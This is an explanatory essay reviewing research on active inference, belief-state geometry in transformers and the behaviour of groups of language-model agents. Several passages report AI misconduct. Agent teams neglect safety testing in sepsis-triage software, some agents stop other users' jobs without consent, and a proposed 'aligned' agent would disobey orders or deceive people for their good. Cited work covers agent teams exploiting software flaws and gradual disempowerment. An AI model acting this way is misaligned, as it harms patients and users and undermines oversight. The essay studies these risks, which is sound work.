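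A reward maximiser in the usual sense has no such term, though it will seek information that helps it earn more reward later. The two kinds of agent can also differ when nothing is ambiguous. For example, an animal might have a preferred distribution in which it finds food 90 per cent of the time, and a choice between a bush that always has food and one that has food 90 per cent of the time. A reward maximiser chooses the first bush. An active inference agent chooses the second, because that bush matches its preferences exactly and so has zero risk, while the first has a risk of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. If the preferred frequency rises to 99.9 per cent, the active inference agent chooses the first bush too.

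Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast is partly notational, because you can turn a reward function into a preferred distribution by making each outcome's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) works out when the two approaches produce the same behaviour. If the agent can't fully observe its situation, the standard active inference scheme can choose the reward-maximising action when it plans one step ahead, but not further. A recursive version, called sophisticated inference, can do so over any finite number of steps.

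Sajid and colleagues also compared the approaches on a modified version of FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. When they removed the reward, the active inference agent still explored, but a Q-learning agent, which learns the value of each action from reward, did not. A Bayesian reinforcement-learning agent that tracked its uncertainty also explored. The advantage seems to come from representing uncertainty, which methods other than active inference can also do.

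### What it might offer alignment

Kulveit hopes for something like a physics of intelligent systems, though he doesn't claim to have one. He thinks it would give us a better chance of aligning AI than a collection of heuristics would. He compares active inference to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when nobody was sure which formulations were equivalent, and he suspects that trying to explain everything with the free energy principle may be too bold.

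Kulveit's most specific proposal concerns language models. In its first phase of training, when it learns to predict text, a model resembles an active inference agent that perceives but never acts. Kulveit argues that this condition is unstable. Once a model's outputs change the world and those changes feed back into what it learns, it should become more like an agent and better at recognising itself. He compares the model to someone watching hundreds of security cameras, who can most quickly find out which person on the screens is her by waving. His argument challenges the safety ideas that some alignment researchers had begun to base on the view that language models are only predictors or simulators.

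The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that a language model already perceives its own actions, since every word it produces becomes part of the text it reads next. Kulveit replied that this feedback occurs when the model is running but not during training, when it forms its deepest models of cause and effect. Developers now also train models on long tasks in which each action changes what the model sees next, so researchers could test his prediction by comparing models before and after such training. In 2024, he offered as evidence that other companies' models often call themselves ChatGPT, as one would expect if they learn about themselves from text about earlier models. This is weaker evidence than such a test could provide, because any good predictor of internet text would make that mistake, whether or not active inference is right.

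*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak et al., 2024) makes a more ambitious proposal. The work comes mostly from outside PIBBSS, though co-author Tomáš Gavenčiak works in Kulveit's group. It starts from the idea that an active inference agent's model of the world contains its preferences. If so, an AI that learned someone's world model would also learn what they want. The main technical problem is structure learning, which means discovering which hidden variables exist and how they cause one another, as well as estimating their values.

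They define a person's well-being as the log probability of that person's observations under their own model, and harm as the negative of this, which is the same quantity as surprise. To sketch Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human or let one come to harm, they give an agent a preference for low harm to others and have it minimise expected free energy. Such an agent should be cautious, because the risk term penalises outcomes that its preferences make improbable, and should ask questions, because answers reduce ambiguity.

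The definition of well-being is the weakest part, because a machine could reduce someone's surprise either by improving their life or by teaching them to expect less. A prisoner who has come to expect nothing but his cell is rarely surprised. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a rock at rest may be aligned with a person without being helpful, that a good model of other people is also useful for manipulating them, and that even a benevolent agent might deceive people for their own good. Their agent would also disobey orders if it judged that doing so would make people better off. They would therefore limit its powers until it knew better than people do what benefits them, but they don't explain how anyone would verify that it did.

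The proposal is also far from a working system. Its best practical evidence is AXIOM, a program that learns models of objects and masters arcade games within 10,000 steps of play. This supports structure learning for objects, but no one has yet built agents that can represent other agents with different world models.

### Wants written as predictions

Filan raised a deeper difficulty in the interview. A belief should change when it doesn't match the world, but a person with an unmet desire tries to change the world. A person who predicts that she will see her hand holding a cup could satisfy the prediction by looking at a photograph of it. Kulveit answered that a still photograph would not fool a brain with a good model of the world, and that the difference between perceiving and acting lies at the edge of the system, where muscles can move and photoreceptors can't. He added that the theory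 predicts some confusion between wishes and expectations, which psychologists can test. For example, someone hoping to meet a friend may see the friend's face in strangers.

Even so, the mathematics keeps the distinction. In *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), preferences have their own symbol, C, which the modeller has to specify separately from the agent's beliefs about how states produce observations. Sajid and colleagues argue that replacing rewards with preferred observations bypasses the problem of badly specified rewards, partly because an agent can learn its own preferences. But a designer who can't specify the right reward will find it no easier to specify the right distribution over observations, and an agent that learns to prefer whatever it can achieve may settle on something nobody wanted.

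The free energy principle raises a problem similar to the one about the rock that maximises expected utility. If it describes everything that persists, we can't use it to distinguish agents from other things that persist. Da Costa and colleagues call their starting point a tautology, because a system's most probable behaviour is by definition the behaviour to which the best model of it gives the highest probability.

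The principle also needs a boundary between the system and its surroundings. Its defenders use a Markov blanket, a set of variables such that, once we know their values, knowing the inside gives us no more information about the outside. For an animal, the blanket would consist of its senses and its actions. Critics accept this as a property of a statistical model but dispute that it marks a physical boundary, since adding or removing variables can move it. Da Costa and colleagues note that active inference models usually draw the boundary around the brain, which leaves a person's arms in the outside world. The modeller chooses to draw it there, which is sensible for studying how someone reaches for a cup.

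Defenders reply that the principle is a framework, not meant to be tested by itself. They say physicists treat Hamilton's principle the same way when they use it to derive equations of motion. Physicists write down the energies of a particular pendulum and check whether it swings as calculated. Likewise, a researcher can build a specific model of how a patient makes choices and see whether it fits better than its rivals. *Forced Friends* disputes the comparison with Hamilton's principle. The defenders' reply explains how individual models can be tested, but it leaves open how much credit the principle deserves when one of them succeeds.

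Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, gives a reason to think the free energy principle deserves little weight. He notes that the principle doesn't precisely define expected free energy. He then derives perception and action from a single KL divergence, using standard machine learning methods and no expected free energy. For perception, this divergence is the same as variational free energy (F). If he is right, researchers can use active inference without accepting Friston's claims about everything that persists.

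### Belief states inside a transformer

The theory's account of perception is the easiest part to check in a machine. If a good predictor has to keep a running belief about hidden states, a trained network should contain that belief. The best-known evidence is *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024). Adam Shai did much of the work as a PIBBSS affiliate. The paper started from computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies what an optimal predictor must remember about the past, rather than from active inference.

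They generated training data with hidden Markov models, machines that move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. One simple example emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle begins with a belief of one third in each state. If she sees a 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random digit, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. If she then sees another 1, she knows exactly where she is, because only the fixed 1 followed by a random 1 could have produced the pair. In general, if η is the belief and T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of emitting symbol x and moving from each state to each other state, the new belief is

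η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that dividing makes the probabilities add up to one.

When a process has three hidden states, each belief about its current state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For a process called Mess3, the beliefs an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol from Mess3, without showing it the hidden states. They then fitted a linear probe, a simple regression, to estimate the correct belief from the transformer's residual stream, the list of 64 numbers it passes from layer to layer at each position. The probe's estimates formed the same fractal.

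A flexible enough regression can find shapes that aren't there, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It survived when they fitted the probe on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs, pairing each input with the wrong one, the fractal collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

A second process tested whether the network stores only its guess about the next symbol. This process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Many of its 36 belief states give the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for later ones. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match, but matched distances between next-symbol predictions with an R² of only 0.31. No single layer contained the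 whole geometry of the beliefs, but all the layers together did.

The processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Shai and colleagues showed that the beliefs were present, but did not test whether the network updates them by anything like Bayes' rule.

### From toy processes to language models

The later work comes from Simplex, which Shai founded with his co-author Paul Riechers, and from researchers elsewhere. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes and supports a theory of how the constraint of parallel attention changes the ideal pattern of belief updating and the shapes that appear inside a transformer. Bayes' rule takes in one symbol at a time, but the attention mechanism reads all the earlier symbols in parallel.

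Another problem is the size of a belief about several processes at once. Five independent processes with three states each have 243 joint states, so a belief about all of them varies in 242 dimensions. Tracking each process separately takes only ten. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a network on symbols that each combined the outputs of five such processes, without marking which part came from which process. The network's activity shrank to about ten dimensions, with a separate subspace for each process. Early in training, networks tended to use this arrangement even when the processes were not quite independent and it made their predictions worse.

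Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, found the same separation when the parts were two simple simulated agents, each responding to the other. They also replaced the network's belief about one agent with the belief that a different history would have produced. The network's predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to what the new belief implied. This is good evidence that the network uses these beliefs, which a probe alone could not have shown, since a network may contain information it never uses. The replacement did not work well for every process they tried.

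*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six full-sized open language models on long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. The language models had not been trained on these processes and had to infer them from the string. The best probes had R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. Inserting a different belief over the last ten letters shifted the predictions towards that belief, while inserting a random belief did not. The researchers had selected processes that the language models could predict well, and they could not establish that the beliefs influence predictions beyond the next letter.

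Ordinary language is harder, because nobody knows the true hidden states. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activity filled a triangle or a tetrahedron. In five of the 13 candidate groups, position within the shape predicted the next word better than any single feature did, at least in some regions. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. Only one group also responded well when Levinson pushed the model towards a corner. Its corners corresponded roughly to writing in the first, second and third person. But it predicted better only near the corners, whereas a real mixture of beliefs should also predict better in the middle. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

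### Why a belief is not a goal

Two animals may both believe with probability 0.8 that there is food behind a bush, but the hungry one goes to look and the one that has just eaten goes to sleep. A probe of their beliefs would show no difference. In the formula for expected free energy, the animals differ in their preferred distribution, P(o|c), and none of these experiments tested for one. The small transformers learned only to predict, and a correct prediction scores the same whether the outcome is good or bad.

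A model also doesn't acquire a goal by tracking someone else's, just as a reader of a detective novel can keep track of what the murderer wants without wanting it too. Finding separate beliefs about two agents doesn't even show that there were two agents, since Ehrlich and colleagues proved that two agents responding to each other could have produced any pair of data streams.

Kulveit agrees that a model trained only to predict text has no real equivalent of fixed priors. He thinks later training may supply something similar by fixing the model's expectations about what a helpful assistant would say. Because the model's predictions are also its output, those expectations would work like wants. Filan doubts that they go deep, since anyone can strip the safety training from a large model for less than $100. Kulveit concedes that they are probably shallower than human ones, because a child builds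 its whole picture of the world around needs it had from the start, while developers modify a model after it has formed its picture.

To find a goal in a network, researchers would need to look for an expectation that stays the same when evidence contradicts it and leads the model to change the world to match it.

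## How groups of agents behave

Even if we knew what one model believes and wants, we still would not know what many models do together. PIBBSS fellows and mentors have asked whether a group can do things its members cannot, whether its members can keep shared rules, and whether the group is itself an agent. These questions are separate, since a crowd can lift a car without having any rules, and people in a queue can follow rules without the queue being an agent.

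### Ants and copies

A hundred army ants on their own will walk in circles until they die, but a whole colony solves difficult problems. *Army Ants*, Reasonable Deviations' notes on a 1989 article by the biologist N. R. Franks, gives this contrast as a reason to study them. When a hunting party meets a gap or a small stream, the workers link their bodies into a bridge for the others to cross. They do this without central control, according to Popular Science's *Army ants could teach robots a thing or two*.

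Matthew Lutz had studied the collective behaviour of army ants, and he drew on that work as a PIBBSS fellow in 2023. He ran a range of experiments on groups of language models, looking for abilities that might appear in a group but not in a single, more powerful model, and for ways those abilities could make alignment fail. Nora and Dusan describe the aim of these experiments but not their results.

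Lutz's comparison of a group of models with one stronger model is stricter than comparing a colony with an ant. It is relevant because developers can replace a group of models with a stronger one, whereas no ant is clever enough to replace a colony. Outside researchers have mostly studied the easier comparison, between a group and one of its members. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that teams of language-model agents exploit previously unknown software flaws substantially more often than single agents do. It also cites evidence that an attacker can combine two models, each safe alone, to carry out harmful tasks that neither completes reliably. But *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites work in which a single agent often matched a team of identical ones, and another study in which coordination made agents less accurate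 on tasks that consist of successive steps.

The analogy with ants passes Simon's test only if the differences between the two kinds of group don't affect the answer, and here they probably do. Ants in a colony are close relatives that follow simple rules, which natural selection has shaped according to how well colonies survive. Copies of a model are more alike than sister ants, can discuss a plan in words, and were usually rewarded in training for working alone.

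Agents can do worse as a group when they are alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 GPT agents choose between roads. When they added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty, presumably because they all reacted to the warning in the same way. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Two other model families shifted in the same direction, but their agents did not all end up on one road.

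Small differences between copies of the same model can help them coordinate. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide their requests to complete eight jobs. When each agent privately received a different number, groups using the model Sol completed 7.25 jobs on average, compared with 6.00 when they had no numbers and 5.12 when all nine had the same number. Gemini improved by a similar amount, but a third model, Haiku, made the same choice in every condition. Ants already differ from one another in this way, since each one stands in a different place and meets different neighbours.

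Ariel Flint, Luca Maria Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that interaction can magnify the biases of individual models, create new ones or reverse a model's preference. These effects change nonlinearly with group size, so researchers can't simply scale up what they learn from a small group.

### Learning a community's rules

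Ninell Oldenburg, another 2023 fellow, worked with Tan Zhi-Xuan of MIT on how a newcomer could learn a community's rules by watching it. PIBBSS paid for part of the work. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) describes a simulated world in which agents gather apples. Apples grow back faster when there are more apples around them, and more slowly as a nearby river fills with dirt. The agents do well only if they leave some apples unpicked and somebody cleans the river. The rules include prohibitions, such as not taking apples from another agent's territory, and obligations, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30 per cent dirty.

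The newcomer assumes that everyone else knows the same rules and mostly follows them while pursuing their own interests. If an agent passes up something it would have liked, that is evidence of a rule. After seeing an action a, the newcomer updates its belief in each candidate rule v separately, using Bayes' rule:

P_new(v) ∝ π(a | v) × P_old(v)

Here π(a | v) is the probability that the agent would have taken action a if the rule were in force. The newcomer estimates it by working out Q_v(a), the value of each action to that agent minus any penalty for breaking the rule. The probability π(a | v) is then proportional to exp(Q_v(a)).

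Suppose an agent comes across a ripe apple on a neighbour's land. Taking the apple is worth 2 to the agent and walking past is worth 0, so without a rule against taking it, the agent would walk past with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. If there is a rule, and breaking it subtracts 4 from the payoff, taking the apple is worth −2 and the probability of walking past is 0.88. A newcomer who starts out 5 per cent confident that the rule exists becomes 28 per cent confident after seeing an agent walk past once, 74 per cent after the second time and just over 95 per cent after the third. Then seeing one theft would bring the newcomer's confidence back to 74 per cent.

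In the first experiment, one newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five of the 68 rules it considered possible. It learned most of the five within 300 steps, whereas trial-and-error methods had needed millions. Averaged over 13 runs, it found 83 per cent of the real rules, but only 32 per cent of the rules it inferred were real. When the experienced agents followed just one rule, the share of inferred rules that were real fell to 6 per cent.

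Some of the false rules overlapped with real ones, for example by setting a slightly different limit on dirt. Others came from coincidence. Because the cleaner kept the river fairly clean, the newcomer never saw anyone move while the river was more than 55 per cent dirty, and concluded that a rule forbade doing so. The newcomer also tended to miss the farmers' duty to pay the cleaner in apples, because farmers had to run after the cleaner to pay, which made the duty hard to carry out.

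Oldenburg and Tan then let agents die and replaced them with newcomers. A community of six preserved a prohibition on picking too many apples even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but it lost its obligations, sometimes even when agents lived for 600 steps. A newcomer can learn a prohibition by watching any agent, but it can learn its role's duties only from the other agent in that role. The agents also chose again every ten steps which uncertain rules to follow, so they sometimes abandoned a duty halfway through. In a final experiment, three newcomers with nobody to learn from still converged on shared rules, many of which served no purpose.

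All these agents had a built-in dislike of breaking rules they believed in. The study therefore shows that agents can work out a community's rules, but not whether they would follow a rule when they could gain by breaking it.

### Cooperation over generations

Aron Vallinder, a fellow on the Cooperative AI track, studied agents that gain by letting others down. Edward Hughes of Google DeepMind mentored him, and PIBBSS helped fund the work. The Cooperative AI Foundation chose this project to present when it described the track in July 2025.

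*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) uses a version of the Donor Game in which twelve agents start with 10 units each. In every round the experimenters pair the agents at random, and one agent in each pair gives away as much as it likes. Its partner receives twice that amount. Agents alternate between giving and receiving for twelve rounds and never meet the same partner twice, so they cannot repay a donor directly. If every agent always gave everything, they would finish with 30,720 units on average, but each agent does better by keeping its own units and still receiving from the others.

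Cooperation in this game depends on reputation. Before giving, an agent sees what its partner gave in the previous round, what the recipient of that gift had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. Without the earlier rounds, an agent that refused to give to a stingy partner would look stingy itself.

Each agent writes a short strategy before play begins. The six agents with the most units at the end survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and the game starts again. Vallinder and Hughes ran this for ten generations, five times for each of three models. All agents in a society ran on the same model.

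Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative across generations on average, and only three of its five societies succeeded. Agents in those three gave away between 50 and 54 per cent of their units in the first generation, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. This suggests that initial giving has to pass a threshold for a society to succeed, though five runs are too few to establish that. Some Gemini 1.5 Flash societies improved for a while and then collapsed, while cooperation among GPT-4o agents declined slightly in all five runs. One GPT-4o strategy from the first generation started by giving 20 per cent, and one from the tenth started by giving 6 per cent.

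The researchers also let agents punish each other by spending units to destroy twice as many of another agent's. Claude societies became richer, although the agents punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters and became much poorer.

These scores describe models that are now old. The experiment also can't show whether selection made the agents more generous. As Vallinder and Hughes noted, new Claude agents often wrote more generous strategies than the ones they had read, so generosity might have risen even if survival had been random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds a neutral condition to address this problem, but in a market where the agents don't know the rules.

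Tests of newer models have mostly used other games, and the results depend on what the models are asked to do. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) told four newer models to write cooperative, aggressive and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, then simulated which kind would take over a population. When the three kinds started out equally common and the agents made no mistakes, cooperative strategies won most often in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative, whereas its predecessor GPT-4o had come last in the Donor Game. But because the models were told which attitude to adopt, the study measures how well their cooperative strategies compete, not how often they would choose to cooperate.

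In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told the models to maximise their own points, then let them choose whether to cooperate. In four one-off games that set private gain against the common good, the newer models almost always chose private gain, while GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of them. The researchers then changed the games to reward cooperation. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 100 that everyone cooperates, average payoffs rose from 7 to 59 when the same players met repeatedly, to 70 when they could let a mediator act for them, and to 80 when they could sign contracts. Reputation helped least, raising payoffs to 32 when players saw only a partner's own record and to 23 when they also saw how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.

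In Vallinder and Hughes's study, the longer history helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperate, and that finding may therefore not carry over to newer models or other games. Selection has a more consistent effect in *CoopEval*. As better-scoring models became more common in a simulated population, cooperation fell when nothing supported it, but rose above 90 per cent with repeated play, mediators or contracts. A designer who wants cooperation therefore has more to gain from changing the rules under which agents interact than from choosing a cooperative model.

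### Teams at work

Two 2026 studies from outside PIBBSS, both supported by Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested agents on tasks closer to office work than to games. Srinivasan and colleagues gave the same programming task either to a single agent or to a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient, and the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

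Software made by teams of agents missed more patients' cases than software made by a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two Claude Opus models and five points or less for two other models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A developer therefore can't predict how safe a team will be from how capable the model is or how it behaves alone.

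Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the psychological effect in which bystanders each leave an emergency to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it. Across models the gap averaged 24 points, but only four points remained once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. A language model identified the behaviours from transcripts with access to each run's outcome, which may have biased it. The explanation also fitted the news task less well. Still, the tests of remedies support the explanation. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most effective remedy put one coder in charge of safety, with permission to change anyone's files, and had the manager write down the safety requirements first.

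Lutz had asked whether new abilities that appear only in groups might make alignment fail. These teams did worse than a single agent even though no new ability had appeared, largely through neglect. The comparison with ants is weakest here. A colony manages without any ant being responsible for it because evolution has tuned the ants' rules to work together. These teams had no comparable tuning, so someone had to be responsible.

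Paliskara and colleagues compared a coordinator serving all users with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. The figures below are for Claude Opus 5 and measure something different in each setting.

| Setting | Coordinator | Team | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | A leader told to put the most valuable jobs first |
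| Programmers sharing a release deadline | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | Knowing the order of priority |
| Urgent patients at a full clinic | 84% of cases handled | 71% | Firm instructions about booking, which raised it to 95% |
| Friends arranging an order or trip | Met a user's special request about twice as often as the team | | Making agents read their messages before paying |

When agents shared a computing budget, larger teams had more idle members. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

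The clinic results are relevant to Oldenburg and Tan's hope that agents can pick up rules without anyone stating them. Opus 5 agents often knew that a patient was urgent but still booked a later day, because a same-day appointment meant moving somebody else. Once they had an explicit rule against this, they did better than the coordinator. But the clinic didn't test learning by observation, because it had no experienced agents already following the rule. Opus 5 teams also did better without a messaging channel, handling 81 per cent of cases compared with 70 per cent for teams that had one in the same runs, probably because the shared patient notes already contained much of what they needed.

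### When the whole is an agent too

Kulveit uses the term hierarchical agency for cases where both a whole and its parts are agents, and discussed the idea in his AXRP interview. A company can want to enter a market while its employees want promotions, and each can influence the other. Standard game theory has trouble describing this because a game starts with a fixed list of players, each with its own available actions and utility function. If we list only the employees, the company is just a name for what they do together. If we also list the company, we count the same actions twice, since it can act only through its staff. Game theorists do study coalitions, but mostly to ask what a set of players could win together and how they would share it.

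A theory that covered both levels would have to explain when a group of agents is itself an agent, and how goals at each level affect those at the other. Averaging the members' goals isn't enough. Suppose three directors rank three plans as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Each director's ranking is consistent, but by majority vote the board prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so no utility function describes its choices. The theory would also need to distinguish a firm that serves its employees from one that exhausts them, even if both make the same profit.

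The sepsis teams show that the problem is practical. Nine copies of one model made a trade-off that one copy working alone would usually have rejected. An observer could describe the team as an agent that cares more about money than its members do. That description would be more convincing if the team had defended its choice, for instance by undoing an outsider's attempt to make the software more cautious. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test this, and their evidence of neglect suggests that the team had no such goal. A firm that replaces anyone who leaves and continues with the same plan is more plausibly an agent.

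Whether a goal belongs to an individual or a group matters more as AI systems take jobs in firms and governments. A system that serves a company may help it exploit its staff, while one that serves each employee may leave nobody looking after the company's legal duties. We would have to say whom such a system is aligned with before calling it aligned. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds that a group may lack safety properties that all its members have, such as accepting correction.

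Kulveit and Ammann extended this concern to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which they wrote with four others outside the PIBBSS programmes. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, people could gradually lose their influence without any AI trying to seize power. A leading objection is that people would still vote and own companies, and could tell obedient AI systems to warn them if they were losing influence and help them regain it. But a company or country that limited its use of AI might lose to one that did not, so people would have to act together. The objection also assumes that if each AI system does what its user wants, the systems together will produce what people want. The sepsis teams are a small counterexample, though their developers could put someone in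 charge of safety, which is much harder for an economy.
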